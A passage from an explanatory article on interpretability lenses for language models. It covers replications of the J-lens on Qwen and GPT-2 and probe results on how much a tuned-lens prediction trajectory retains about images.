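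If this result holds up, the middle layers can represent a task the model still has to do, which is even less like a next-token guess than an intermediate answer is. But the result is preliminary, because the researchers picked the prompts and example completions by hand, and steering can change a model's output just by damaging the model.

### What the independent replication found

The reviewer was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read, and reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, and telling the model to hold something in mind had a moderate effect, but the rhyme-planning and arithmetic tests failed. The reviewer thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

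On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Claude, the two swaps worked at different depths, which was the main evidence against the idea that the model's representation of "France" simply contains some of "Paris". The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris. Even so, the strongest evidence that a model uses intermediate steps comes from Anthropic's own models, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way.

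The review also cites a comparison of J-lens versions. Those that measured effects only on the current position were just slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. On this reading, most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including later positions, as we would expect if the middle layers hold information for later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues put less weight on the differences between versions and describe the results as fairly consistent.

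### The failed replication on GPT-2

The beginner's post that measured GPT-2's preference for common tokens was mainly an attempt to replicate the J-lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models. Its main test checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. The two were nearly tied at the remaining layer.

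This test measures how well each lens predicts the next token, which the J-lens isn't designed to do. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same ranking in Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the next-token output. Even a perfect J-lens could score below the other lenses on this test, so the result doesn't contradict the original findings.

The post's other test covered the five tokens after each prompt, which is closer to the method's purpose. At layer 9 of the smaller model, the J-lens did worse by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it gave the actual tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. In the larger model the gap grew with distance, from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest.

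Even this isn't quite the right test, because most upcoming tokens are ordinary words like "of", which depend on the grammar of the sentence, while the J-lens tends to show concepts the model may never write down, such as "halfway". A fairer comparison would use questions with a known intermediate step, as Gurnee and colleagues did, but small GPT-2 models may not be able to answer them.

Still, the gap is too large for the choice of test to explain all of it. The J-lens gave the model's top token a median rank of 40,992 at the earliest layer, with the constant that favours common tokens subtracted. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 25,000. Noise alone shouldn't make the readings worse than chance, so something was probably wrong with the averaged Jacobian in the early layers.

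The first few positions may be part of the problem, because their hidden states can be unusually large. When the post's author left more of them out of the average, up to 32, the typical rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and say they don't know whether smaller ones keep intermediate results in the same way. The logit lens already works well on GPT-2, so a corrected lens has less room to improve on it.

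### What a prediction trajectory keeps

A tuned-lens trajectory might retain some of the other information in the hidden states, even though each reading is a prediction of the next token. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much it retains in their three image models. They asked each model whether a certain object was in the image and told it to reply in one word. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the image from the hidden state at the best layer, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the model's final scores for those two words.

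For Qwen3-VL-8B, the linear probes gave these results:

| What the probe predicted | Baseline | Hidden state | Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | Final "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% |
| Whether a photo included a person, when the question was about something else | 50% | 94% | 75% | 50% |
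| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 |

The trajectory kept less information than the hidden state but far more than the final pair of scores. It contains the scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, which makes 66 to 82 numbers depending on the model. The way these scores vary from layer to layer depends on the object's colour and size, and a probe can detect those differences, so the trajectory contains information about the object as well as the model's changing answer.

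Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the final output also contains much of the hidden state's extra information, even though the model doesn't need to count the other objects to say whether there is a blue sphere. When they gave the probe as many of the model's top final scores as there were numbers in the trajectory, it identified the object's colour 85% of the time and its size 81% of the time. Its average error in the number of other objects was 1.27. The extra information in the hidden state therefore may not count against the completeness claim.

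Those scores are the model's next-token prediction, yet they depend on details unrelated to the answer. So finding such details in a middle layer doesn't show that the layer does anything besides predict the next token. The swaps in Claude are stronger evidence, because changing what the middle layers held changed what the model went on to write.
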